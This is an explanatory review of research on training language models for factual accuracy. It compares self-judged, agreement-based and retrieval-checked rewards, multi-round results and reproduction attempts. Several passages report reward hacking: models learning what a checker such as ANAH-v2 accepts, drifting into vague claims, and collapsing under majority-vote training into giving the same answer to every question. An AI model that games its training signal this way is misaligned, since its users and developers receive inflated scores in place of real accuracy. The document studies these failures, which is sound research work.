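Suppose one biography makes three claims that the judge rates at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, for an average of 0.75. A second biography leaves out the doubtful claim and averages 0.925. A third replaces it with a claim rated at 0.85 and averages 0.90. Both score higher than the first, so the model can improve its score by saying less or by choosing claims it is more confident in.

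The models were overconfident when prompted to judge answers without further training, so Zhang and colleagues tuned a copy to judge better. They sampled answers to about 82,000 questions, compared each with a reference answer, and trained the copy to choose "true" for the correct ones and "false" for the rest. The tuned judge looks nothing up when it scores a biography, but its scores aren't purely the model's own confidence, because it learned from labelled answers.

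Most of the gain depended on tuning the judge. After one round, Llama 2 7B's factual precision on biographies of 100 people rose from 40.5% to 46.5% with the tuned judge and to 42.7% with the untuned one. For the older LLaMA-7B, precision rose from 30.7% to 38.3% with the tuned judge and to only 31.3% with the untuned one.

### Scoring sentences by agreement

*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACPO, which builds preference pairs without labelled answers or a stronger model. ACPO treats each sentence as one fact. The model writes 30 answers to a prompt, and a small language model groups sentences with similar meanings. A sentence scores +1 if its group contains at least two sentences and −1 if it is the only one. The answers with the highest and lowest totals form a preference pair. Scoring takes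 about 3 seconds per prompt, compared with 23 minutes when GPT-4 extracts and checks the claims.

Since the score is a total, an extra sentence raises it on average if it has a better than even chance of matching another. The rule therefore pushes a consistent model towards longer answers and an inconsistent one towards shorter answers. The results roughly fit this pattern. Preferred answers were slightly longer than rejected ones for Llama 3 8B, the more consistent of the two models tested, and slightly shorter for Phi-3 Mini, a smaller Microsoft model.

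### Rewarding a model for declining

Averages and totals both leave out the option of not answering. Piché, Milios and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection*, included it with a reward that depends on a target accuracy $\rho$. For an answer with $S$ true claims and $F$ false ones, the reward is

$$R = S-\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,F,$$

and a refusal scores zero. If a share $p$ of $N$ claims is true, this equals $N(p-\rho)/(1-\rho)$, so answering pays only when $p$ exceeds the target. Above the target, more claims earn more. The penalty is the one Kalai and colleagues proposed for exam-style questions, applied to each claim separately. At a target of 50%, a false claim cancels a true one, and at 80% it cancels four.

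ReSearch estimates the reward without a reference text. The model writes several answers and rates from 0 to 100 how well each claim agrees with sentences from its other answers. It then writes again with the claims it rated above the target in its prompt. Piché and colleagues ran two passes of this search or continued until the best expected reward stopped rising. The model's parameters don't change between passes, so "iterative" in the title refers to the search, not to rounds of training. The researchers add a stock refusal with a score of zero to the candidates, and pair the best candidate with the worst for a single round of DPO.

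### Fewer claims or better ones?

The table shows how one round of DPO changed biographies under each method. The claim counts for ACPO are estimates, calculated by multiplying average precision by the average number of claims. Those for ReSearch are derived from its published rewards and totals, counting a refusal as an answer with no claims. The test sets differ, so figures can be compared only within a row.

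| Method and model | Precision | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned p(True), LLaMA-7B | 30.7% → 38.3% | 7.7 → 8.5 | 16.9 → 13.5 |
| Tuned p(True), Llama 2 7B | 40.5% → 46.5% | 8.8 → 12.1 | 12.7 → 14.4 |
| ACPO, Llama 3 8B | 55.9% → 58.0% | 34 → 39 | 27 → 29 |
| ACPO, Phi-3 Mini | 41.7% → 51.8% | 37 → 35 | 52 → 32 |
| ReSearch, Llama 2 7B | 45% → 86% | 6.2 → 5.4 | 7.3 → 0.7 |
| ReSearch, Mistral 7B | 31% → 83% | 4.1 → 2.4 | 9.2 → 0.4 |

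Precision rose in every row, but Llama 2 7B under the tuned judge and Llama 3 8B under ACPO made more false claims per biography than before. Both wrote more, and the added material was more accurate than their old average but still contained errors.

Phi-3 Mini improved mainly by leaving out false claims, about 20 per biography, while losing only two true ones. Brevity alone would not have produced this gain. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model to prefer its shortest answer, biographies shrank to about 11 claims, but precision was 42.8%, hardly above where it started. Simple sharpening also explains little of the gain, because always choosing the original model's most probable next word gave a precision of 42.9%.

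ReSearch has by far the largest effect, and most of it comes from refusals. Llama 2 went from declining 1% of biographies to 52%, and Mistral from 1% to 73%. When Llama 2 did answer, it still made about 13 claims, almost as many as before. It had learned to skip certain people, presumably mostly those it had little information about. Losing 0.8 true claims per prompt to avoid 6.6 false ones seems a good trade-off for most purposes, though users whose questions go unanswered may disagree.

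On historical events the same model declined only 16% of the time. True claims rose from about 5 to 8.5 per prompt, and false ones fell from about 9 to 5. Some of that improvement came from vaguer statements. In an example from Piché and colleagues, the original Mistral model gave exact dates in 1652 for a battle in Delaware Bay and placed it in the Anglo-Dutch Wars. After training, the model wrote only that British and American forces fought the battle during the American Revolutionary War, which is less detailed but more accurate. Claim counts don't measure this loss of detail, because a vague claim counts the same as a precise one.

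Piché and colleagues also tested the models on 30 invented people and 30 invented historical events, where refusal is the only right response. Most of the trained models declined nearly all of these, but Llama 2 seldom declined to describe an invented event after DPO. They suspect it had over-optimised the reward, which also encourages vague claims when the model is unsure.

### What a second round did

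Only ACPO reports factual accuracy after a second round. Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure on Phi-3 Mini, using new answers from the model trained in the first round, and tested the resulting model on biographies.

| | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency score | −5.61 | 1.27 | 2.30 |
| Factual precision | 42.9% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| Claims per biography | 85.3 | 67.1 | 80.5 |

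The judge's measure improved in both rounds, but precision rose in the first round and then lost about 40% of that gain in the second. The second round added 13 claims, of which about nine were unsupported.

Chen and colleagues blame overfitting, since the first round had already gone through its training data 25 times. The scoring rule may also have contributed. After the first round made the model more consistent, more of its sentences had a better than even chance of finding a match, so longer answers began to score higher. This is one run on one small model, and the result after two rounds was still better than with no training. But the theory of self-judging predicts this pattern, which appeared as early as the second round.

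### Can a model judge facts better than it can recall them?

All these methods rely on the model's judgement containing information that its ordinary answers do not. This difference is usually called the generation-verification gap, and two careful studies of it seem to disagree about how it applies to facts.

Song and colleagues define the gap as the rise in accuracy when a model keeps only those of its own answers that it judges to be right. They sampled 128 answers to each of 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Qwen-2 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters were right 14%, 29% and 41% of the time, and keeping only the answers each model judged to be right raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point. The researchers had expected this because a model can usually state a fact it has learned, and has nothing to check an answer against if it hasn't learned the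 fact.

The gaps were positive in mathematics but did not last. In repeated rounds on grade-school problems, the gap fell almost to zero after the first round when the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model only labelled each answer correct or incorrect. When models wrote out their reasoning before each verdict, the gap lasted two or three rounds, and it closed about as quickly for a 72-billion-parameter model as for a 7-billion one. The answers also became less varied. By the end, a large batch of answers was less likely than at the start to contain even one correct solution, perhaps because the judge had been rejecting rare correct answers.

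In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease, so that no model could have seen them before. They trained eight models from four families on paraphrases of each fact. Every model learned to recognise the facts before it could produce them. During further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented ones collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

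Both results can be right, because the two teams measure different things. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $g$, and its judge accepts correct answers with probability $a$ and the model's own wrong answers with probability $b$. The gap in Song and colleagues is then

$$\frac{ga}{ga+(1-g)\,b}-g.$$

The gain in accuracy from using the judge is zero if the model never produces the right answer ($g=0$), however good the judge is, because there is nothing right to keep. It is also zero if the judge accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones ($a=b$). Davidson and colleagues mainly measure whether the model accepts a correct answer and rejects a false one when somebody else supplies both, rather than this gain. A model that has partly learned a fact may pass their test long before it can produce the fact itself.

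How well a model rejects false answers depends a great deal on where they came from. On NBA games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. It accepted 80% of the correct scores that Davidson and colleagues supplied and rejected 88% of the false ones. If it judged its own scores equally well, keeping only the scores it accepted would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%. But its own wrong answers are the ones it finds plausible, and if it accepted 70% of them, accuracy would rise only to 53%. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether a model can improve by choosing among its own answers, so their result doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

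They define a second gap for answers that the model itself produces, which is the accuracy of its verdicts minus the accuracy of its answers. This gap can also differ sharply from the one in Song and colleagues. If a model is right 10% of the time and rejects 99% of its answers, whether right or wrong, its verdicts are 89% accurate and the gap is 79 points, but filtering its answers by those verdicts would not make them more accurate.

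A model's confidence can be a good guide to which questions it should decline even when it is a poor guide to which answer is right, and this helps explain why biographies improved at all. Filtering, as Song and colleagues define it, compares answers to the same question. Suppose a model is always right on half of its questions and always wrong on the other half. Even a judge that could tell the two halves apart perfectly would leave accuracy unchanged, because no question has both right and wrong answers to choose between. The same judge would be very useful for deciding when to decline, which is how ReSearch uses it. It would also be useful for biographies, where the model can replace a doubtful birth date with a fact about the person's career. A short question about the birth date doesn't allow that substitution.

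### Confident errors

When a model gives the right answer in most samples but not all, such as the correct birthplace in 20 of 30, training with a confidence judge can make it give that answer more consistently. If all 30 samples contain the same error, a judge based on agreement rewards the error, and so does one based on p(True) if the model rates the claim as likely true when shown it. Training can then make the model more certain of the error but cannot remove it, as with the question that a model gets right only 40% of the time.

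Zhang and colleagues measured how often Llama 2 7B, acting as the judge, gave a correct answer a higher p(True) than a wrong one. It did so 80% of the time on common-sense questions but 51% of the time, about chance, on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions. Tuning with labelled answers raised the TruthfulQA figure to 59%.

Training with the untuned p(True) judge lowered the share of Llama 2's written answers that were truthful from 50.4% to 44.5%, and two judges based on agreement gave almost the same result. Only the tuned judge, which had seen reference answers, raised the share, to 55.1%. The models also became more willing to give an informative answer, and TruthfulQA counts "no comment" as truthful, so part of the fall may be due to fewer refusals. The older LLaMA-7B, which started at 30.4%, improved with all four judges, so confidence was evidently of some use.

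Facts that change pose a similar problem. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a new answer to an old question, the models soon produced only the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. A p(True) judge would probably score the two answers similarly. A judge based on agreement would favour the new answer, since that is what the model now writes. GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 showed signs of the same problem. They were worse at rejecting a wrong song for a given position in the US music charts if that song had held the position a week earlier or later.

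### Long runs on agreement

No published study has rewarded agreement among a model's own answers on factual recall over a long training run and tracked errors throughout, so the evidence comes from mathematics and science problems. In that work, the judge is usually the majority vote that He and colleagues studied. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also proves that majority voting reinforces the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct.

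*From the Inside Out* (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter model through continuous training on problems from a US mathematics competition. Agreement among its answers rose much faster than in a run that used the known answers as the reward, but without a matching rise in accuracy. This fits the runs by He and colleagues, in which accuracy eventually fell while the reward kept rising. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the same sequence of early improvement and later collapse.

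*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a stranger failure. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model answered 0 to unrelated problems. In one problem about preparing a sugar solution, the model's working reached the correct 68.4 grams, but its final line gave 0. All the sampled answers agreed, so the reward was perfect. The idealised theory treats each question separately, so it does not predict that a model would reach agreement by giving the same answer whatever the question.

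The factual counterpart would be a biography so general that it fits almost anybody. Thirty such biographies would agree closely, and a fact-checker would find few errors in them. ReSearch's answers moved slightly in this direction, becoming vaguer after a single round.

Researchers have proposed safeguards, such as intervening when correct answers begin to disappear from the vote. These can slow the process, but as noted in the overview, the reward still depends on the model's own answers. How often collapse occurs is also unsettled. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that majority votes can sometimes replace known answers, depending on whether the errors across a batch of questions share a direction. For factual questions, the most likely shared error is a habit of guessing.

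*The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) models how majority-vote training locks in an answer, and predicts before training starts which questions could still end up with a different one. This may let developers identify the other questions in advance, where further rounds would mostly make the model more confident in its existing answer.

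## Results when answers are checked against an outside source

Checking answers against an outside source can reveal mistakes that a model makes consistently and that a confidence judge rewards. Researchers have used such checks in single rounds of DPO, in up to three rounds of training, and in continuous online training.

### From an answer to a score

Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, use a typical checker, which works in five steps:

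1. GPT-3.5 splits the answer into single claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own.
2. GPT-3.5 writes a search query for each claim.
3. A search program finds the three most relevant passages in a copy of Wikipedia from December 2021. The checker can search a second time for the same claim.
4. GPT-3.5 decides whether the passages support the claim.
5. A formula turns these verdicts into a score for the whole answer.

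The fact judge in Lin and colleagues followed much the same steps. Methods differ most in the last step. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, and the source supports 14, contradicts 2 and does not address 4. Then 70% of the claims are supported and 90% are not contradicted. A pass-or-fail rule that rejects any answer with a contradiction would give it zero. If the model drops the two contradicted claims, the first two scores rise to 78% and 100% and the answer passes, although four of its claims remain unconfirmed.

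### Retrieval compared with confidence

Tian and colleagues compared a retrieval judge with a confidence judge on the same two tasks, using one round of DPO. They trained the models on ten biographies of each of 296 well-known people and on answers to questions about 150 medical conditions, then tested them on other people and conditions. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B.

| Training | Biographies: error rate | True / false claims | Medical: error rate | True / false claims |
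|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 29.9% | 12.2 / 5.2 | 36.5% | 11.8 / 6.8 |
| then DPO, confidence judge | 15.4% | 11.3 / 2.1 | 29.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 |
| then DPO, retrieval judge | 10.5% | 17.1 / 2.0 | 21.7% | 12.5 / 3.5 |

In biographies, the model made about two false claims per answer with either judge. Its error rate was lower with the retrieval judge because it made more true claims, 17.1 compared with 11.3. On medical questions, the retrieval judge reduced the number of false claims as well.

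The comparison somewhat favours retrieval because the confidence scores came from the older Llama 1 and so did not measure Llama 2's own confidence. When Tian and colleagues trained Llama 1 instead, the retrieval judge's lead on biographies shrank from 4.9 points to 2.9. The program that scored the training answers also graded the results, so the model might merely have learned to score well with it. Tian and colleagues tested this by asking people to check Llama 1's answers against Wikipedia. In these human checks, training with the retrieval judge raised accuracy from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions. The improvement is therefore real, but people did not check the confidence-trained model's answers, so the size of retrieval's lead is less certain.

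### Three rounds of FactAlign

Huang and Chen repeated the process for three rounds. Their training method, based on Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), uses answers labelled individually as good or bad, so it needs no preference pairs. An answer counted as good if its F1@100 was above 0.75. They also labelled individual sentences as good only if the source supported every claim in them, so training could avoid favouring false statements in a mostly accurate answer. In each round, they wrote new prompts, sampled answers from the latest model and added them to the training data, along with a general set of preferences.

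The table shows the results for Gemma-2B, a small Google model. The test prompts asked for as much detail as possible.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1@100 | 61.7 | 77.1 | 86.5 |
| Factual precision | 77.4% | 78.4% | 79.6% |

F1@100 rose by 15.4 points in the first round and by 9.4 over the next two, but precision rose by only 2.2 points in total. Most of the improvement came from longer answers, which grew from an average of 67 claims to 135. Multiplying these averages by the error rates suggests that unsupported claims per answer rose from about 15 to 28.

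At the start, an answer contained roughly 52 supported claims, far below F1@100's target of 100, so adding a claim raised the score on average if it had better than about a 31% chance of being supported. By the third round, the average answer had passed the target. After that, more rounds could raise the score only by improving precision, so the gains would have slowed even if the training worked as well as before.

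F1@100 can be misleading. In one of Huang and Chen's comparisons, it rose from 61.7 to 68.9 after one round of training on the general preferences, without factual data, while precision fell from 77.4% to 69.9%. They describe this as an improvement in factuality.

The sentence labels improved precision, which was 78.4% after one round of training with them and 73.3% without them. Results were also better for Llama 3 8B, which already wrote long answers. Its precision rose from 71.9% to 78.5% over the full training, and unsupported claims fell from about 34 per answer to 29. Its F1@100 rose by 7.3 points, although Amatya and colleagues measured a gain of only 2.7 points when they re-tested the released model.

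### A reward for online training

The checker in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* is fast enough for online training. It processes the claims in parallel and takes under five seconds per answer, down from about two minutes. In a continuous run, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to reason before answering, with the reward

$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda_1\log(1+S) + \lambda_2 J.$$

Here $S$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. $J$ is 1 if a judging model prefers the answer to one by the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first term is factual precision, with an extra 1 to avoid dividing by zero. The second term discourages very short answers, and the third discourages irrelevant ones. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model in an early experiment said he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

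The detail term also makes it easier for a doubtful claim to raise the reward. Suppose 30 of an answer's 44 claims are supported. With $\lambda_1 = 0$, adding another claim raises the reward on average if it has more than a 67% chance of being supported. With $\lambda_1 = 0.1$, the threshold falls to 58%.

The table gives averages over six test sets. The win rate compares each model's answers with the original model's for general helpfulness.

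| Reward | Precision | Supported / unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 / 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 / 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail ($\lambda_1 = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 / 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, preference ($\lambda_2 = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 / 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda_1 = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 / 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda_1 = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 / 17.0 | 45.7% |

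The second trained model scores best on the factual measures but has the lowest win rate, because it had learned to add true general statements that had little to do with the question. Training on precision alone did not make the model say less, though the researchers had feared it would, but some of what it added was also irrelevant. The preference term fixed most of this, even though winning the comparison counts for no more than ten points of precision. The main model uses this term and no detail term.

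This study included no human check. The final tests used different models from the training checker but the same general method of extracting and verifying claims, so they could share some of the checker's mistakes.

### Online training compared with one-off DPO

The same study tried one round of DPO. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and differed in precision by more than ten points. The more accurate answer is often shorter because it leaves out false statements. DPO can therefore train a model to give short answers rather than accurate ones, so the researchers used only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 10%.

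DPO reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as the main online model's 68.1%, but its win rate was only 37.8%, compared with 54.4%. About two-thirds of the win-rate gap comes from the preference term rather than from online training, because the online reward included that term while the DPO pairs reflected precision alone. The online model trained on precision alone is a fairer comparison, and it won 43.5%.

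*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner comparison because it used the same rewards with both kinds of training. Both started from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Precision here is measured on biographies, and the win rate on general factual requests.

| Reward | Training | Precision | Win rate |
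|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | One-off DPO | 53.0% | 47.2% |
| Precision only | Online | 57.6% | 29.6% |
| Precision and coverage | One-off DPO | 54.9% | 56.9% |
| Precision and coverage | Online | 55.7% | 79.3% |

With either reward, online training improved precision more than DPO did, but it made answers less helpful when the reward ignored coverage and more helpful when the reward included it. Sampling new answers continuously seems to optimize the reward more effectively, so anything the reward omits matters more.

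### Checking the facts before training

Li and colleagues do the Wikipedia searches for their combined reward before training begins. The base model writes eight answers to each training question. A checker compares their claims with Wikipedia, and the supported claims form a checklist for that question. The supported and contradicted claims are also used to train a small model to estimate whether a claim is true. This preparation took 20 hours. Scoring then took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for a reward that searched Wikipedia each time.

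The reward has three main parts: the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly, the share it gets right among those it mentions, and the average truth estimate over all its claims. Smaller terms cover format, length and general quality. The checklist encourages the model to say more, and the truth estimate discourages it from making claims that are probably false. Li and colleagues tested them separately in continuous runs on the 14-billion-parameter base model. The middle columns show coverage and precision on questions based on Wikipedia articles, with coverage measured against a target of 32 supported claims.

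| Reward | Precision, biographies | Coverage | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.8% | 66.1% | 43.5% | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 67.8% | 42.4% | 95.0% |
| Truth estimate only | 69.6% | 36.9% | 72.4% | 36.8% |
| Both | 61.2% | 68.1% | 55.2% | 94.6% |

Using the truth estimate alone gave the highest precision but nearly halved coverage. Using both parts made the model more accurate without reducing coverage, though precision rose less than it did with the truth estimate alone.

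Li and colleagues call their goal consistency with the model's own knowledge, but their method uses Wikipedia to determine which claims count as true, so the judge does not measure confidence alone. The checklist can contain only facts that the base model stated in at least one of its eight answers. If the model always gives the same wrong birth date, the truth estimate may discourage that date, but the checklist will not include the right one.

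### Pass or fail

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use a simpler reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. A 32-billion-parameter model compares the whole answer with relevant web pages. The reward is 0 if the model finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. The researchers collected the pages before training, which saves time. They left out prompts for which they found fewer than three pages.

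The researchers compared this reward with three alternatives on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. All the runs were continuous except DPO, which used pairs they had collected once. The long answers were biographies and descriptions of other subjects.

| Training | Long answers: unsupported claims | Short questions: wrong answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
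| General-helpfulness judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| DPO on factual precision | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| Claim-by-claim score | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Pass or fail | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

Training with the general judge made long answers less accurate, as it had in the biographies Lin and colleagues studied. In one example from Chen and colleagues, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Training with the claim-by-claim score greatly reduced errors but made answers less helpful. The pass-or-fail reward reduced errors further, with little loss of helpfulness.

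Chen and colleagues argue that a pass-or-fail reward is harder to exploit because a change of style earns no partial credit. The reward also strongly favors leaving out doubtful claims. If each claim has a 95% chance of avoiding a contradiction, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims passes 36% of the time and one with 10 claims passes 60% of the time. After training, biographies contained an average of 13.6 claims, down from 30.0. The number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, while the number of false ones fell from about 21 to 5.

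The model also learned to decline, and did so on 55% of the short factual questions in PopQA. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from 71 to 27, while right answers fell from about 20 to 18. When the instructions required a guess, accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so the model had not forgotten the answers.

This is a very good trade, but the reward alone does not explain it. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1, the same as a correct answer. The earlier formula then requires 100% confidence to attempt a question, so a model does best by declining whenever it is unsure. In the earlier invented example, where the model begins by declining half of the questions, three rounds under this rule would cut wrong answers from 35 per 100 questions to 8, but would also cut right answers from 15 to 3.

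Chen and colleagues prevented this by penalising drift from the original model and stopping training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%. In one test with a weak penalty, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, but tripling the penalty prevented this.

### When the model can see the source

In the experiments described so far, the judge could consult a source but the model had to answer from memory. In studies where the model describes an image or answers from a document, the model can consult the source too. Several of these studies report results for more than one round of preference training.

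In *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that answers questions about images. In the first round, the preferred answers came from existing datasets. In the second, the model wrote five answers to each prompt, and a separate classifier, given the image and a correct answer, estimated how likely each was to contain a hallucination. Yu and colleagues paired the answers with the lowest and highest estimates, and dropped prompts on which all five answers passed or all five failed.

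Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, trained the same model for two rounds without an outside judge, after a stage of imitation training. They used the DPO reward described earlier, which measures how much more probable an answer has become relative to the previous model. They computed it once with the image ($r_{\text{image}}$) and once without ($r_{\text{text}}$), and scored each answer by

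$$r_{\text{image}} - 0.7\,\max(0,\; r_{\text{text}} - r_{\text{image}}).$$

An answer loses points if its probability has risen more without the image than with it, which suggests that the model is relying on language patterns instead of the image. The model scores its own answers, but the image provides information that a confidence judge for biographies lacks. The method relies partly on reference answers, which sometimes replaced the preferred answer when the model's own answers were unsuitable.

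The table shows the share of answers with hallucinations. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions about images, while Object HalBench and AMBER test image descriptions. The starting point for IRIS is the model after imitation training.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, MMHal-Bench | 61% | 50% | 30% |
| Classifier, Object HalBench | 55.0% | 48.7% | 12.3% |
| IRIS, AMBER | 25.5% | 17.5% | 11.3% |
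| IRIS, Object HalBench | 24.0% | 17.3% | 8.7% |
| Fixed human-made pairs, AMBER | 25.5% | 23.1% | 19.0% |
| Fixed human-made pairs, Object HalBench | 24.0% | 19.0% | 17.3% |

With the classifier, the hallucination rate fell by 50.8% on MMHal-Bench and by an average of 79.5% across two measures on Object HalBench. The share of objects the model mentioned on AMBER fell only slightly, from 51.6% to 48.6%, so saying less does not fully explain the improvement. IRIS kept this share steady, but its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench stayed at 50% in the second round. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because many of the benchmark's questions require counting or comparing objects, while their method mainly teaches the model to rely on the image.

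The last two rows come from a comparison in *IRIS* that used the same human-made pairs in both rounds. The model improved much less than it did with fresh pairs from its own answers. Yu and colleagues similarly found that most of their improvement came in the second round, when the model began learning from its own answers. When they used reference answers as the preferred ones in that round, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 24.3%, compared with 13.7% when they used the model's own answers and kept the rest of the training the same.

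Across the recorded rounds, errors usually fell steeply at first and then levelled off. FactAlign gained 15 points in its first round and fewer than five per round after that, and IRIS improved less on AMBER in its second round than in its first. The main exception is the classifier experiment, where the first round used other people's answers. No experiment ended with a worse main error measure than it had after the first round, but two or three rounds are too few to rule out a later rise.

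### Faithful to the source or true of the world

Being faithful to the source and being correct are nearly the same thing for an image description, but for a document they can conflict when the document is wrong. In *REFO*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) train models to follow a supplied document, using repeated rounds of DPO with 1,000 new queries and documents in each outer round. In the first step of a round, the preferred answer is one the model wrote with the document, and the rejected answer is one it wrote without it. In later steps, the preferred answer comes from the current model and the rejected one from its predecessor. A fixed scoring model checks both answers against the document, and training uses only pairs in which the preferred answer scores clearly higher.

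One test prompt states that the fourth season of the television drama *Chicago Fire* has 775 episodes, then asks how many it has. The trained model attends more to the supplied text, and a perfectly faithful model would answer 775. Following the text is useful when the document is more reliable than the model's memory, but here it produces an absurd answer. A rising faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would be right without the document.

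The distinction may also explain why the gains on images were so large. A model can learn to look more carefully at images, which helps with new ones too, but no comparable habit helps it recall birth dates. Training without the source can mainly teach a model which remembered facts to state and which to leave out.

### Does an outside check make repetition safe?

When a model judges its own answers, the worst risk is that it becomes steadily more certain of its mistakes. Checking the answers against a reliable outside source removes that risk, but some further rounds of training may still not improve the model.

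Even a perfect judge can't pick a correct answer when every sampled answer contains a mistake. When Yu and colleagues kept the prompts on which all the answers passed or all failed, the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate ended at 65%, compared with 34% when they dropped those prompts and 61% before any training. The classifier that checked the answers had seen the image and the correct answer, so a lack of information can't explain the result.

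Training a model on better answers does not necessarily help either. In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model using preferred answers it had written with a reference document. After one round, 39% of its sentences were correct, down from 49% before training. When the model had written the preferred answers unaided, the figure rose to 78%. Lin and colleagues found the same with biographies.

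A judge that checks answers against a source needs a rule for claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Huang and Chen count them as unsupported, which discourages true statements about poorly documented subjects. Under the pass-or-fail reward, they pass. Suppose a model writes four answers about an obscure politician. Two give a birth date that a web page contradicts, one says that it does not know, and one invents a childhood story that no page mentions. The last two both pass, so training makes both more likely. Over many rounds, training with such a judge could replace errors that are easy to disprove with errors that nobody can check. Li and colleagues leave undecided claims out of the data for their truth estimate, but the estimate must still score similar claims during training.

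Most of these experiments are weak tests of hallucination because their subjects are well documented. Tian and colleagues, for example, used only people and medical conditions that have Wikipedia articles.

A statement that a scientist made important contributions to chemistry is easier to support than one that gives the year of a particular discovery. Chen and colleagues found that training with the claim-by-claim score led to more general, superficial answers. When they rewarded the share of claims that the source did not contradict, the model learned to add correct but less relevant statements. Claim counts can't detect either change. A separate judge of helpfulness can, but it brings back some of the biases of general-helpfulness judges.

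A model trained with a factual checker can learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. Gu and colleagues used a model called ANAH-v2 to label each sentence of an answer as correct or hallucinated. Training then ignored the hallucinated sentences in preferred answers and the correct ones in rejected answers. After one round, ANAH-v2 counted 66% fewer hallucinated sentences on the test questions, but FActScore counted only 13% fewer unsupported claims on the same questions. Part of this difference may be harmless, because the two programs count different things and Wikipedia, which FActScore checks claims against, may have little on some of the subjects. But some of the improvement probably came from the model learning what ANAH-v2 accepts. If developers use the same checker in every round, training can keep reinforcing the fabrications it accepts, as it can with a general judge.

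The published runs also stop early by design. Chen and colleagues ended training when other abilities declined too far, and Wang and colleagues ended a series of steps as soon as the faithfulness score stopped rising, then kept the best model. This is sensible for a developer, but it means the results come from the part of training in which the method was still working.

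## Independent reproductions and the reliability of factuality scores

Training against a checker can teach a model to exploit the checker's mistakes, so a published gain means more when another team can reproduce it. Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods. They first rebuilt each one in its original set-up, as far as the released code and data allowed, then used all five on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and ran the same tests on each trained version. No method's results reproduced in full, and none clearly beat Llama as Meta released it.

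### The five methods

Earlier sections described three of the methods. FLAME, by Lin and colleagues, uses one round of DPO with a general judge and a fact judge. FactAlign, by Huang and Chen, runs for three rounds. FactGRPO is Amatya and colleagues' name for the continuous method in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. This method rewards factual precision and adds a small bonus if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's.

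The other two train on short questions with known answers. *KnowRL* has an imitation stage, called a cold start, followed by a continuous run. Its reward adds a format score (+1 or −1) to the terms described earlier, which give +1 for a refusal and some credit for accurate reasoning behind a wrong answer.

*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the model answer each training question six times. The model counts as knowing the answer if at least one response matches the reference, and as "honest" if all six mean the same thing. These two criteria sort the questions into four groups, and the prompt states each question's group in words. The model learns first by imitating reference answers and then in a continuous run. In the full system, a second model looks up Wikipedia passages and corrects the answer.

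FAITH's reward is 1 point for a correct answer, plus a bonus between −2 and +2 set by the question's group. The bonus is the same whatever the model answers, so it cancels from the odds between two answers. The remaining reward is 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, which always favours guessing.

### Results in the original set-ups

| Method and measure | Training | Published | Reproduced |
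|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME, biography precision compared with ordinary DPO | One round | +5.6 points | +2.6 points |
| FLAME, win rate against ordinary DPO | One round | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign on Gemma-2B, F1@100 | Three rounds | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
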